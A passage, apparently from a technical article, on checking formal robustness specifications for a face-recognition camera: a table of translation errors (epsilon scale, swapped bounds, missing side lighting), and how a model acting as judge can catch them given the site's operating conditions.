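| The query requires an unchanged decision, not a correct one | The answer is the same as for the original photograph | Yes |
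| Epsilon is 0.001 instead of 0.1 | Each value may fall by up to 0.001 | Only if the requirement contains a number |
| Epsilon refers to standardised values | Each input may fall by up to 0.031 | Only if the specification includes the standardisation |
| Someone swapped the bounds of one pixel value | Probably nothing unusual | Unlikely in a file with 75,264 lines |
| No component covers a face with one brighter and one darker cheek | Each component matches its own description | Not if the judge sees one component at a time |

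The check works best when the requirement is precise. If the company has written "from 49% to 184% of normal light", a judge can detect that a query stops at 70%. If the company has written only "darkened images", any epsilon above zero is consistent with the requirement. The formal text should also be short, because Amster and colleagues tested only single contracts and theorem statements. A specification in Vehicle or CAISAR is therefore much more suitable than a raw VNN-LIB file. A VNN-LIB query also describes the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour, so a model that translates it without accounting for this may report the opposite of what the engineer meant.

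The judge is also likely to raise false alarms. Each local query concerns one photograph, while the requirement concerns faces in general, so a strict judge could reject every query. The engineer can avoid this by giving the judge the full claim, including how the company chose the photographs and what share of them must pass.

The missing side light is the most serious mistake in the table, because it lies in the step from the original sentence to the three components. To find it, the judge has to compare the three translations, taken together, with the phrase "lighting variations". It also needs the information that a lamp stands on one side of the door and that the camera adjusts its exposure. The company can supply this by giving the judge the site manager's list of operating conditions and asking which component covers each one. The judge should answer that no component covers low sun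 from the left.

The engineer can also generate pictures from each set and show them to the site manager, who can then see two problems without reading a formula. A random picture from the darkened box looks speckled, because each pixel darkens by a different amount, and no picture in either box has one cheek brighter and the other darker than in the original.
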